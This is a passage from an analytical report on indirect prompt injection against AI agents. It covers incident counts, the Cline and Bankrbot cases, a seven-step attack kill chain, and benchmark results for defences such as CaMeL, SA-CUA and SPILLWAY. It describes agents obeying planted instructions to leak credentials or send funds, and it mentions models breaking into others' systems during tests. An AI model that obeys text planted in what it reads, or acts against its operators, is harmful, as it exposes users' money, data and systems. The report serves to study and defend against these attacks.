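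If one agent in 200 obeys, the $3 scheme would earn $15 for every 1,000 agents that read the page, while a demand for $5,000 would earn $25,000. The second figure is too high, because a large payment is more likely to exceed a spending limit or require approval. But the gap is large enough that fraudsters may lose interest in small payments and look for agents with more to steal.

There is little sign yet of a rapid increase in attacks. Nakibly and Babo collected every public bug report and proposed code change created on GitHub from June to September 2026, and found 15, 5, 8 and 4 attacks in those months, respectively. Eleven of the June attacks were near-identical posts by one account on one day. Without them, the monthly numbers are 4, 5, 8 and 4. The total number of new reports and proposed changes grew by 55% over the same period. Numbers this small could hide a moderate rise or fall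 in attacks, but not a tenfold rise.

Google's 32% rise, if it was real, came earlier and on a different part of the web, so the two findings do not conflict. Neither can show how attackers have responded to Meta's and OpenAI's personal agents, because both companies launched them in September 2026, the last month of the GitHub count.

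## Attacks that reached real victims

An attack on the programming agent Cline got further than the attempts researchers counted on GitHub. In February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline that installed unwanted software on users' computers. The thief most likely got the credential by planting instructions for another agent, which sorted Cline's bug reports.

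### The altered release

Programmers use Cline as a code editor extension or from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to read and answer bug reports on Cline's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by filing a report. The agent could run commands, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that it had more permissions than the job required.

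The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within days. In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), he says he reported it privately on 1 January and tried three more times to reach the company, including a direct message to its chief executive. He received only a ticket number. On 9 February he published his findings, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

The agent had no access to the credentials for publishing Cline, but an attacker who controlled it could reach the automated process that released new versions, which did. Cline therefore began replacing those credentials too. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), when staff tried to replace one of them, they deleted the wrong credential and left the exposed one working. The management page they used to check their work showed no active credentials. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold credentials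 that still worked. Khan told Cline, which assured him the next day that it had revoked them all.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving credential to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It matched the previous release except that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source personal agent. The security firm StepSecurity detected the release 14 minutes later, based on the times in *Incident 1680*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Cline replaced the release after about eight hours.

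Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data, and Willison (2026) was thankful that the attacker had only installed OpenClaw. The same method could have delivered a program that steals passwords. Users still received a powerful agent they had not asked for, so Cline's statement that OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk" is too generous. *Awesome AI Agent Attacks* (webpro255, 2026) reports that in April SecurityScorecard found 40,214 copies of OpenClaw reachable from the internet and judged about 63% of them vulnerable to takeover. That is a good reason to remove an unwanted copy, but it is not evidence that the Cline release led to further damage.

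### Confirmed facts and a probable cause

Cline acknowledges that a stranger's text could steer its bug-sorting agent, that the company left an exposed credential active, and that a third party used that credential. It explains how an attacker could have used the agent to get the credential, but does not say that this attacker did. The security firm SafeDep wrote in *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* that the exact method of theft "has not been publicly confirmed". Khan wrote only that the publisher was "presumably" someone who had exploited the flaw he reported.

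The compromise is certain, and a planted instruction probably caused it. The circumstantial evidence is strong. Khan found unusual failures in Cline's release process between 31 January and 3 February, with a telltale sign of a tool he had written and published. He says he tested the flaw only on his own copy of the project. The credential used on 17 February was one that the flaw had put at risk, and Cline lists prompt injection among the techniques involved. But Khan could not establish that the intruder got in through the bug-sorting agent, which he called the most obvious path.

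The dates also bear on whether researchers should publish such flaws. If the intruder caused the earlier failures, the break-in had begun by 31 January, nine days before Khan published, so his disclosure did not prompt it. The timing may suggest otherwise because the altered release came eight days after he published. Publication also got the agent removed, after his private reports had failed to.

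### Downloads and machines

StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the altered version, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, a repost of an article from The Hacker News. The number of compromised machines is probably lower than the 4,000 some headlines reported, because one developer may download a program several times, automated build systems fetch it repeatedly, and security companies take copies to inspect.

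The figure is also close to the program's normal traffic. It had about 90,000 downloads a week, which works out at

90,000 × 8/168 ≈ 4,300

for an average eight hours. Microsoft's security researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. This confirms that the release affected real computers, but their number is unknown and was probably well below 4,000.

### What Cline changed

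Cline abandoned the bug-sorting agent and decided that any similar automation in future would be able to read but not run commands. It cut a connection between its release process and its other automated jobs. It also replaced its long-lived publishing credential with a system that ties each release to a recorded build, so there is no permanent credential to steal. When staff revoke a credential, they must now test that it has stopped working. Cline also promised to watch for security reports and set deadlines for dealing with them.

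Cline concluded that letting a language model run commands while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access" (a shell is a program that carries out typed commands). Cline's other mistakes had little to do with AI. If it had answered Khan's first report promptly or deleted the right credential, the altered release would probably not have appeared. Such mistakes are common, and here an agent that took directions from strangers probably gave someone the opening to exploit them.

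### Money sent by a trading agent

The clearest loss of money came on 4 May 2026. Bankrbot, the agent of a service called Bankr, trades cryptocurrency on instructions in public posts on X. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the agent, including that of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. An outsider got Grok to post a reply containing a payment order, and Bankrbot obeyed it. It sent the outsider tokens worth $155,000 to $200,000 from Grok's wallet, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026).

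Bankrbot was a confused deputy because the order came from the account that controlled the wallet, but on behalf of someone with no right to the money. Bankr had foreseen the problem and made an earlier version of its agent ignore everything Grok posted, but the developers left that block out when they rewrote the agent. They have since added a stronger block.

Most of the money seems to have been returned. A Bankr developer said that the recipient had returned 80% and that the rest would be discussed with the token's community. Another outlet reported a full return, but *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* found no direct confirmation of either figure. The OECD's incident monitor classed the transfer as realised harm in *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). The monitor wrongly reported losses from Zscaler's two web schemes, but it was right about this transfer, which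 Bankr itself announced.

On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 users' wallets. It promised to refund any losses but gave no cause for the breach. According to MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026), Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had again exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot, partly through prompt injection. Yu also identified three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000, though some of that money may have come from elsewhere.

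### Larger losses with other causes

These three cases may not be a complete list, but few others come close to qualifying. The security vendor PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* has dozens of entries up to 21 October 2026, but most of those involving prompt injection describe researchers' demonstrations. This tracker and similar lists also include large losses, but these generally had other causes.

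| Incident, 2026 | Reported loss | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean hackers, January to March | About $12 million in cryptocurrency | The hackers used AI tools to prepare their own attacks |
| Lobstar Wilde, February | Over $250,000 in tokens | An agent got the amount of a gift wrong |
| Customer of an AI relay service, April | $500,000 in cryptocurrency | The service itself was malicious |
| PocketOS, April | A company's live database and its backups | A programming agent deleted them without an attacker's involvement |
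| Instagram, June | Up to 20,225 accounts | Meta's account recovery chatbot did not check who owned an account |

The Lobstar Wilde incident is the closest to a prompt injection. The agent managed a cryptocurrency project's funds, and a stranger on social media asked it for a small sum to treat a sick uncle. It agreed but sent tokens worth more than $250,000, according to AI Productivity's *AI Agent Tried to Send $4, Accidentally Transferred $250K From Its Treasury*. The stranger's message led the agent to make a small gift, but the agent's own error caused nearly all of the loss.

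The Instagram thefts harmed far more people than the Cline release did, but they involved no planted text. The attackers asked the chatbot to link their email addresses to other people's accounts, and the remedy was an ordinary ownership check.

### A review of 36 attacks

Several researchers, among them Bruce Schneier, think that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all term that obscures how much the attacks have changed. In January 2026, Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argued that attacks on language models now unfold in several steps, like conventional malware. An expanded version by Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) reviews 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026. A "kill chain" is the series of steps an attacker goes through to reach a goal, and this one has seven:

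1. The attacker gets instructions in front of the model.
2. The instructions overcome the model's safety training.
3. The hijacked model finds out what it can reach.
4. The instructions survive beyond a single session.
5. The attacker sends new orders.
6. The attack spreads to other agents, users or systems.
7. The attacker achieves the goal, such as stealing data.

An attack can skip steps, and none of the 36 went through more than five. The attacks got longer over time. None of the three from 2023 had four or more steps, compared with 7 of 12 from 2024 and 15 of 21 from 2025 and early 2026. That makes 22 attacks with four or more steps, but the count is "at least twenty-one" in the paper's summary and "at least fifteen" in its introduction. The classification also involves judgement, since the boundaries between steps are not always clear.

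Only one of the 36 cases involved a loss of money. In November 2024, someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Players in this public game paid for the chance to persuade the agent, so the money was a prize rather than a victim's savings. The attack had only three steps. The other 35 cases, including EchoLeak, appear to be the work of researchers. Many of these attacks worked on widely used products, which supports the claim by Brodt and colleagues that the threat is "not merely theoretical". But the growing number of steps in the attacks reflects what researchers have learned to demonstrate, which may be well ahead of what criminals do.

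The Cline compromise came too late for the review but fits its argument better than most of the cases in it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), a shorter essay, appeared on the website Lawfare on 13 February, four days before the altered release. It presents prompt injection as only the first step of an attack, which gives defenders later chances to stop it. Cline had such a chance when it replaced its credentials.

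### Why there may be more victims

All three cases left public traces. Anyone can inspect a published program, and cryptocurrency transfers appear on a public ledger. If an agent forwarded a confidential contract from a private mailbox, outsiders would have nothing to inspect, and the owner might see no hint of it in the agent's reply.

People who investigate an attack may not find the evidence they need. Cline compared its published releases with the original code file by file, but no one has confirmed how its credential was stolen. CryptoSlate could not examine the post that misled Grok because it was no longer online.

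Companies also have little obligation to tell the public about these attacks. Many countries require them to report leaks of personal data, but generally not to say that a planted instruction caused the leak. If the agent leaked only source code, they may not have to report anything. Vendors do not always warn their customers either. In April, researchers showed that comments on GitHub could hijack programming agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. All three companies paid the researchers a reward but published no security notice, according to webpro255, so their customers had no particular reason to check whether they had been attacked.

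Outsiders' lists have gaps as well. PointGuard AI's tracker has no entry for either of the Bankr cases, though both were public.

Criminals have begun to target email, which the web surveys could not cover. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that on 22 October the email security company Sublime Security observed fake invoices for around $88,000 that also contained instructions for any AI agent reading the recipient's mail. The emails mostly went to financial controllers, who can approve payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) had reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Both reports are evidence that criminals intend to use these attacks, but they do not show that the attacks caused losses.

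### Why hidden losses need not be large

If a share d of all successful attacks becomes public and k are known, the total is about

k / d.

The three known cases would imply a total of 30 if one in ten becomes public, or 300 if one in a hundred does. Nobody has measured the fraction that becomes public, so either total would be a guess.

Multiplying the known financial losses in the same way would probably exaggerate the total, because large thefts are harder to hide than small ones. A company that loses $10 million has to account for it to its auditors and insurers. Data thieves also often advertise what they have stolen. In April, for example, someone offered to sell data stolen from the web hosting company Vercel for $2 million, though that theft did not involve a planted instruction.

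Two much larger counts do not show how many victims prompt injection has harmed. In a survey of 418 organisations by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 65% reported at least one security incident related to AI agents in the past year, but the survey covered all such incidents, including unintended actions, not just those caused by planted instructions. The nonprofit OWASP counted 450 reported prompt injection incidents from 1 January to 11 April 2026, but reported incidents are not the same as confirmed victims.

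Some successful attacks probably harmed victims without leaving a public trace. But a lack of reports is not evidence of large losses, so anyone who claims such losses needs other evidence, such as insurance claims or stolen data for sale.

### The predicted disaster

In December 2025, Willison (2025) wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection "in the absence of any headline-grabbing examples" of economic harm. He was discussing Johann Rehberger's essay on the "normalization of deviance", Diane Vaughan's term for how an organisation that ignores safety rules and gets away with it comes to treat the unsafe practice as normal. The term is often used to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

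Willison expects AI to go the same way. "My prediction is that we're going to see a Challenger disaster," he said in an interview for Lenny's Newsletter, as quoted by StationLM. Another summary of the interview, *AI state of the union*, describes the disaster he expects as a catastrophic prompt injection attack that makes headlines, and says he had predicted one for three years running.

No such disaster had become public by early December 2026. The Cline compromise could have become one. Khan had warned that an attacker might send malware to millions of programmers, but the actual attacker reached a much smaller group and installed a legitimate program. The first Bankr theft took no more than $200,000, and most of the money was reportedly returned. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, but no outsider was directing them.

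According to Second Brain's *LLM predictions for 2026*, Willison also predicted that coding agents would cause a major security incident that year. Such an incident could happen without any planted instruction, so it would not test the narrower prediction.

Three years without a disaster are some evidence against a very high risk. If the chance of a disaster had been 50% each year, the probability of three years without one would have been 0.5³, or about 13%. With a 10% chance, it would have been 0.9³, or about 73%, so those three years are hardly any evidence against a risk of that size. They are also a poor guide to the coming year, because millions of people set up personal agents only in the autumn of 2026.

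Normalization of deviance implies a quiet period before the accident. The space shuttle had flown 24 missions before Challenger was lost. Willison's warning is therefore plausible but hard to test, since he set no date by which the disaster must happen.

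## Tests of the defences

Whether the disaster Willison predicts happens depends partly on how well developers defend their agents. They can filter what the model reads, ask the user to approve its actions, enforce limits outside the model, or train the model to resist planted instructions. Most products combine several of these methods.

A fair test of a defence must measure at least the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completes. Delay, running costs and false alarms matter too, because people turn off protection that gets in their way.

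### Training a model to resist

Training usually starts with an attacking program that writes planted instructions, tries them on the agent in a simulated environment and keeps those that work. The developers then train the model on these attacks, rewarding it when it ignores the planted instruction and still finishes the user's task. Finishing the task is the harder part, because the model can't simply refuse, as it can with a jailbreak. An email with a planted instruction may also contain the meeting time that the user asked for.

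He, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) reported a case in *PIPETTE* where a larger collection of attacks produced a less safe agent. They ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar kinds of attack. The most effective attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the other copy in 27.5%. The researchers also tried a second model and a second training method. In three of the four comparisons, training on the larger collection produced the weaker agent.

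The "three of four" result is weaker than it sounds. The gap between 47.5% and 27.5% is 19 tasks against 11, but the other three comparisons each differed by only one or two tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the test was also unusually hard, because the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The finding also compares two trained agents, so it doesn't show that training is worse than no training.

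He and colleagues plausibly suggest that once an attacking program finds a trick that works, it can keep earning its reward by repeating the trick in new words. When they grouped the attacks by technique, they found that both collections had stopped adding many new techniques early on. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a similar case, in which adding attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. According to the same paper, Google DeepMind tries to avoid this problem by rewarding its attacking program for new techniques rather than new wording, and OpenAI by requiring that its own program not settle into a single style.

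Training can also make an agent worse at its job. The table shows how many of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks the two models completed when they were not under attack. "Practice" means the model tried the tasks itself and received a reward for good results. "Imitation" means it learned to copy the actions it had taken when there was no attack.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 40.2% |
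| Practice, RL-Hammer's attacks | 54.6% | 29.9% |
| Practice, PISmith's attacks | 60.8% | 25.8% |
| Imitation, RL-Hammer's attacks | 49.5% | 15.5% |
| Imitation, PISmith's attacks | 53.6% | 16.5% |

Llama lost more than half its usefulness under imitation. A likely reason is that the models learned to give up whenever a text contained anything that looked like a command.

Both problems seem avoidable. He et al. built an attacking program that earns extra reward for new techniques, and trained models to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of the ordinary tasks, slightly more than before. When an attacker could revise its attacks about 250 times, they succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 hard tasks for each of three models. However, these models are small, and a 10% attack success rate is still high for an agent that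 can make payments.

Training against one kind of attack can make another kind more effective. *AutoPI* describes a model that had learned to recognise instructions planted in tool results. Early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text the user had pasted in.

### Screening what the agent reads

A filter is a separate program that examines incoming text and blocks, deletes or marks anything suspicious. It can work with any model, and developers can update it without retraining the agent.

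Filters can do very well against attacks they have seen before. PIGuard, a program built to detect planted instructions, stopped every fixed attack on an agent based on OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini. But in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), 28% of attacks that adapted to PIGuard succeeded. Adaptive attacks have defeated many defences that scored well on fixed tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), they raised the attack success rate against two such defences from as low as 1% to more than 95%.

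False alarms are a problem even for an accurate filter, because most email is harmless. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, and a filter catches 99% of those but flags 1% of harmless emails. Out of 10,000 emails, it will flag about 100 harmless ones and, most likely, the one attack. Roughly 99% of its alarms will be false. If the filter deletes what it flags, the user loses about 100 harmless emails. If it asks her to decide, she soon learns to ignore the alarms.

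Some filters take little compute to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested one that cleans up tool results before the agent reads them. On a typical AgentDojo task, the agent used about half as much input as it did without protection, but the total output, including the filter's, was 2.67 times as large.

### Several defences at once

Adding more defences should catch some of the attacks that a single defence lets through. *DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by combining 13 published defences in 65 ways on AgentDojo. The table shows three of the combinations against fixed attacks.

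| Defences | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate | Average time per ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | 15 seconds |
| Text markers and fewer tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 23 seconds |
| Action checker and text cleaner | 50.0% | 0.0% | 935 seconds |
| Text markers, action checker and two text cleaners | 5.0% | 0.0% | 11 seconds |

The four-layer combination stopped every attack before the researchers adapted them, but the agent finished only 2 of its 40 ordinary tasks. It was probably fast because it gave up early. With the two-layer combination of markers and fewer tools, the agent completed almost as many tasks as it did without defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each combination, 8% succeeded against each, so the extra layers made the agent nearly useless without making it safer.

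In 30 of the 38 failed tasks, the cause was interference between the layers, such as when one layer removed information that the next one needed. Repairing these conflicts raised the completion rate from 5% to 35% without letting any of the fixed attacks through. Security agencies often recommend layered defences, and this study is consistent with that advice, but a company should test its layers together, on real work as well as on attacks.

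### Asking the user

An agent can also ask the user for approval before it sends, pays or deletes anything. The user knows what she asked for, so she can catch an attack that the model doesn't recognise, but people often approve things they shouldn't.

One reason is that agents ask for approval too often. If an agent asks 30 times a day and one request in 3,000 comes from an attacker, the user will see about one bad request every 100 days, among 2,999 harmless ones. Almost anyone would stop reading carefully. Willison (2025) warns in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that people who face constant requests may end up saying "yes" to everything. He adds that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jetlagged. Anthropic's experiment with approval requests suggests that such lapses in attention are normal.

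The other reason is that requests often show too little. From "Send the report to this address?", the user can't tell whether the address came from her contacts or from a stranger's email. The problem is worse for agents that operate a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same click can log the user in, delete her data or open a malicious website, depending on what is at that point on the screen. She would learn almost nothing from a request that showed only the click.

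Approval also makes an agent less convenient, because one that works overnight has to wait until morning for an answer. It therefore makes sense to require approval only for a few rare actions that are hard to undo, and to show the user what will happen, who will receive it and where the details came from. The request also has to reach her through a channel that the agent can't use, unlike Circle's emailed passcode.

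### Limits outside the model

Ordinary software can limit what an agent does even when the model has been deceived. The simplest limit is to withhold a tool, so that an agent with no means of deleting files cannot be tricked into deleting them. A more flexible limit allows only actions that fit the user's request. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on Ma's GPT-4o-mini agent. Of these, only Progent, which restricts tool calls in this way, also withstood adaptive attacks.

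Such limits make an agent less general. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. The paper's designs constrain agents in order to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". The researchers think the added security justifies this loss of generality, even though makers advertise agents as able to do almost anything.

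### The inbox example with CaMeL

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, in a paper from Google DeepMind. It uses two language models. The planner can choose tools but never sees text from outside. The reader sees that text but has no tools. In the inbox example, where a stranger's email asks the assistant for a document, CaMeL would work roughly as follows:

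1. The user asks for a summary of last night's emails. The planner sees only this request and turns it into a short program: fetch the new emails, have the reader summarize them, show the user the summary.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the emails. The planner doesn't see them.
3. The reader summarizes the emails, including the stranger's. It may be deceived by his request, but it has no way to open or send a document.
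4. The software shows the user the summary and stops, because the program has no further steps.

The stranger fails even if his text completely deceives the reader, because the plan was fixed before anyone opened his email.

A fixed plan is not enough when the task itself involves sending something. Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in his last email and send him a reminder. The plan must include an email, and the model that reads Bob's message supplies the address. A planted instruction could make that model supply the attacker's address instead. Willison's 2023 proposal to separate the planning model from the reading model had this weakness.

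CaMeL deals with this by labelling each piece of data with its source. Anything derived from that data inherits the label. Bob's address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted. Before sending the reminder, the software checks a rule, such as "send only to trusted recipients". If the address is already in the user's contacts, the software sends the reminder. If not, it can block the reminder or ask her. No language model takes part in this check, so an attacker can't use injected text to persuade a model to approve the message.

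### How well CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests support the claim about security but show that the defence makes the agent less useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL with and without the rules that check the labels. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when the agent used a model called MiMo-v2.5. With them, every attack failed, but the agent's usefulness fell sharply. Separating the two models therefore provides only part of CaMeL's protection.

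In CaMeL's own evaluation, two attacks counted as successful. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic check wrongly scored this as obeying the injected instructions. In the other, the user had told the agent to make a payment as a document directed. CaMeL's designers consider such cases beyond what it can protect against, because the user has given her authority to whoever wrote the document. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently built systems left much the same cases unsolved, which suggests a limit of the whole approach rather than a mistake in one design.

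CaMeL doesn't guarantee that what the agent reads is true, either. In the inbox example, the stranger could still make the summary misleading. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested 108 attacks that tamper with data instead of giving commands. In CaMeL's normal mode, 23.1% of them succeeded. Its strict mode was the only defence tested that stopped them all. The others let through between 22.2% and 50%.

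The protection also takes extra computation to run and work to set up. For a typical AgentDojo task, *Indirect Prompt Injections* found that CaMeL needed 2.82 times as much input and 2.73 times as much output as an unprotected agent. Its planner has to write a program for data it will never see, so someone must describe the format of each tool's results in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, calls this a modest, one-time job. Writing the security rules and keeping them up to date may be a bigger burden. Willison, who has worked on software security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such rules through.

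### Agents that operate a screen

CaMeL's fixed plans are a poor fit for an agent that uses a mouse and keyboard, which normally looks at the screen before every step. In January 2026, Foerster and colleagues addressed this by having the planner prepare for many possibilities. For example, the plan might tell the reader to check for a cookie notice and include different steps for "yes" and "no". The average plan had about 40 such branches, compared with fewer than 4 on AgentDojo.

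The researchers report that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. With the design in place, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 57% of the 109 tasks it could do without protection. That figure is generous because it counts a task as done if any of five attempts succeeds. On a single attempt, the model completed 28%. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected one.

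An attacker cannot add steps to such a plan, but may be able to influence which branch the agent takes by deceiving the reader about what is on the screen. The researchers showed that this could lead the agent to a malicious website, and the two extra checks they tried did not reliably prevent it.

SA-CUA, a design from October 2026, lets the planner see part of the screen (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026, *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*). The design hides everything by default and then uncovers only what outsiders cannot change, such as menus and toolbars. If the task needs a detail from a hidden area, the software first checks it against an independent source, for example by comparing an email address with the user's contacts. An attacker can make this check fail, but he can't get an address of his choosing through it.

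The table compares SA-CUA with the screen version of CaMeL and with an unprotected agent, all using the model Qwen3.8-27B. An attack counts as successful if it worked in any of three runs.

| Agent | Attack success rate, 65 attacked tasks | Attacked tasks completed | Ordinary tasks completed, 36 tasks | Ordinary tasks completed, 99 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 46.2% | 95.4% | 58.3% | 90.9% |
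| CaMeL, screen version | 0.0% | 18.5% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| SA-CUA | 0.0% | 86.2% | 30.6% | 50.5% |

SA-CUA is a large improvement on the earlier design, but it still completed only a little over half as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent. It hid all the free text that outsiders could have written, but also between 62% and 77% of the harmless items on the screen. It used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times when the system could reuse earlier input. It also cannot do some tasks at all. For example, if a user wants a laptop with certain features, the only description may be the seller's, which the agent cannot check independently.

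Seip and colleagues also gave ten of their hardest attacks to ordinary Claude models with Anthropic's standard protections. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task, though ten attempts are too few to establish that it is safe. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two, both times sending a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague. Many users may still prefer a well-trained model that does all the work to a design with guaranteed security that does half of it.

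### Checking only where things go

Another recent design, *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, November 2026), gives up some of CaMeL's goals in exchange for speed. It mainly checks where an action will send something. An email or payment can go ahead if the user named the recipient, or if the recipient came from a field that software fills in, such as the sender of an email. An address that appears only in the body of a message is not enough, unless one of a few fixed rules or a second check shows that the user meant it.

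Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY with three models in AgentDojo's four settings. With SPILLWAY in place, AgentDojo's standard attack never redirected an action to the attacker. SPILLWAY added less than half a second per task, while three rival defences added as much as 22.7 seconds and still let some attacks through in most of the tests. One of them, Progent, had done well against Ma's adaptive attacks, so a defence's ranking can depend heavily on who tests it and how.

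The zero calls for some caution because SPILLWAY also removes suspicious text before the model reads it, and one of its rules targets the template that the standard attack uses. The destination check is more reassuring because it doesn't depend on the attacker's wording. Attacks from a program trained to hijack agents succeeded 0.6% of the time on average, but the program had not adapted them to SPILLWAY.

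The design also doesn't stop an agent from sending false information to the right person, and its guarantee doesn't cover false statements in the agent's answer. The bunq assistant's phishing message was a harm of this kind.

### What Google and OpenAI expect

In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for Google's AI security team that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Google runs a continuous cycle in which its staff, automated programs and outside researchers look for new attacks, and the company then generates variations of them to retrain its filters and its Gemini models. Google can respond faster with fixed rules, including user confirmation and limits on how tools can be combined, because engineers can change a setting sooner than they can retrain a model. Gavish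 says that training has made attacks on Gemini less successful without making the model less efficient, but gives no figures.

Dane Stuckey's 2025 warning about determined adversaries suggests that OpenAI also expects attacks to continue, and the company keeps training its models against new ones. The CaMeL paper describes a defence with stronger guarantees than either company's products, but still says that prompt injection is "not fully solved".

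These statements are fairly good evidence, because companies that sell agents would gain a great deal from announcing a solution. They also have some reason to be modest, since a company that promised complete protection would look worse after the first theft. But the test results give no reason to think that they are withholding a solution.

### What the government agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published joint advice for organisations that use agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers many risks besides prompt injection, including agents that misunderstand their goals. Its main advice is to assume that an agent may behave unexpectedly and to limit in advance the damage it could do.

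The agencies ask organisations to follow least privilege, never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access and replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job is done. This would have helped Cline, whose attacker used a long-lived credential that the company thought it had revoked.

They also want organisations to keep earlier versions so that they can undo what an agent does, and to require human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as deleting important records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because a planted instruction might persuade the agent that no approval was necessary.

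Finally, the agencies call for constant monitoring of the agent's actions as well as its final answers. A hijacked agent's reply may give no sign of the attack. The agencies also say that the agent should not be able to alter the logs, and that a person should review any request to delete them. They acknowledge that the logs can be very large and repetitive, and that agents can work faster than people can watch them, which makes monitoring difficult.

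The strictest recommendation is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Few commercial products are limited to such tasks. A personal agent with access to someone's inbox handles sensitive material all day. The guidance is for governments and companies rather than private users, but a company that followed it literally could not let an agent read its executives' email. The agencies accept this restriction and tell organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

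### Choosing what to give up

Someone deploying an agent today can have a general assistant that a stranger may occasionally hijack, or a restricted one that fails at many ordinary tasks. Which is better depends on what the agent could lose. Ignoring running costs, a restricted design that stops every attack is worth having if

q × L > d × v,

where q is the chance that a task on the unrestricted agent ends in a successful attack, L is the loss from such an attack, d is the drop in the share of tasks completed and v is the value of a completed task.

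SA-CUA completed 30.6% of one set of ordinary tasks, compared with 58.3% for the unprotected agent, so d is about 0.28. If a completed task is worth $5, the restriction costs about $1.40 per task. If one task in 10,000 would otherwise end in a successful attack, the restriction saves more than it costs only when the average loss per attack is above roughly $14,000. A loss that large is very unlikely for an agent that sorts newsletters but possible for one that pays suppliers, since criminals have already sent fake invoices for around $88,000 containing instructions for AI agents.

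Many deployers can avoid the choice by dividing the work. One agent can browse the web without access to anything private, while another handles the accounts and never reads text from strangers. This only works if the second agent doesn't simply take instructions from the first, so a person or a fixed check has to control what passes between them. Users can also reduce the risk by naming the action they want, such as "pay this invoice if it matches the order" instead of "deal with my email". Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and left the agent to do whatever the text said.

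Nobody knows q for a real product, and it will change as attackers and models improve. L is easier to control. A company can give its payment agent an account with only $500 in it, let its email agent write drafts but not send them, and keep backups that no agent can reach.

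## How this differs from a model escaping control by itself

Limits on an agent's access protect its owner from strangers who try to steer it, but an agent can also do damage on its own. Loss of control means that a model acts against its operators' intentions in pursuit of a goal, with no outside party involved. For years this was mostly a prediction, but in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that one of its models had broken into someone else's systems during a test.

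The two risks are easy to confuse because in both cases an owner may see an agent use real access for something she never wanted. *AIjacking Goes Beyond Prompt Injection* (mbgsec, 2025) traces both to a single weakness, which is that an AI will pursue its user's goals, an attacker's or its own "all the same". Still, the causes differ enough to call for different evidence and partly different remedies.

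| | Indirect prompt injection | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
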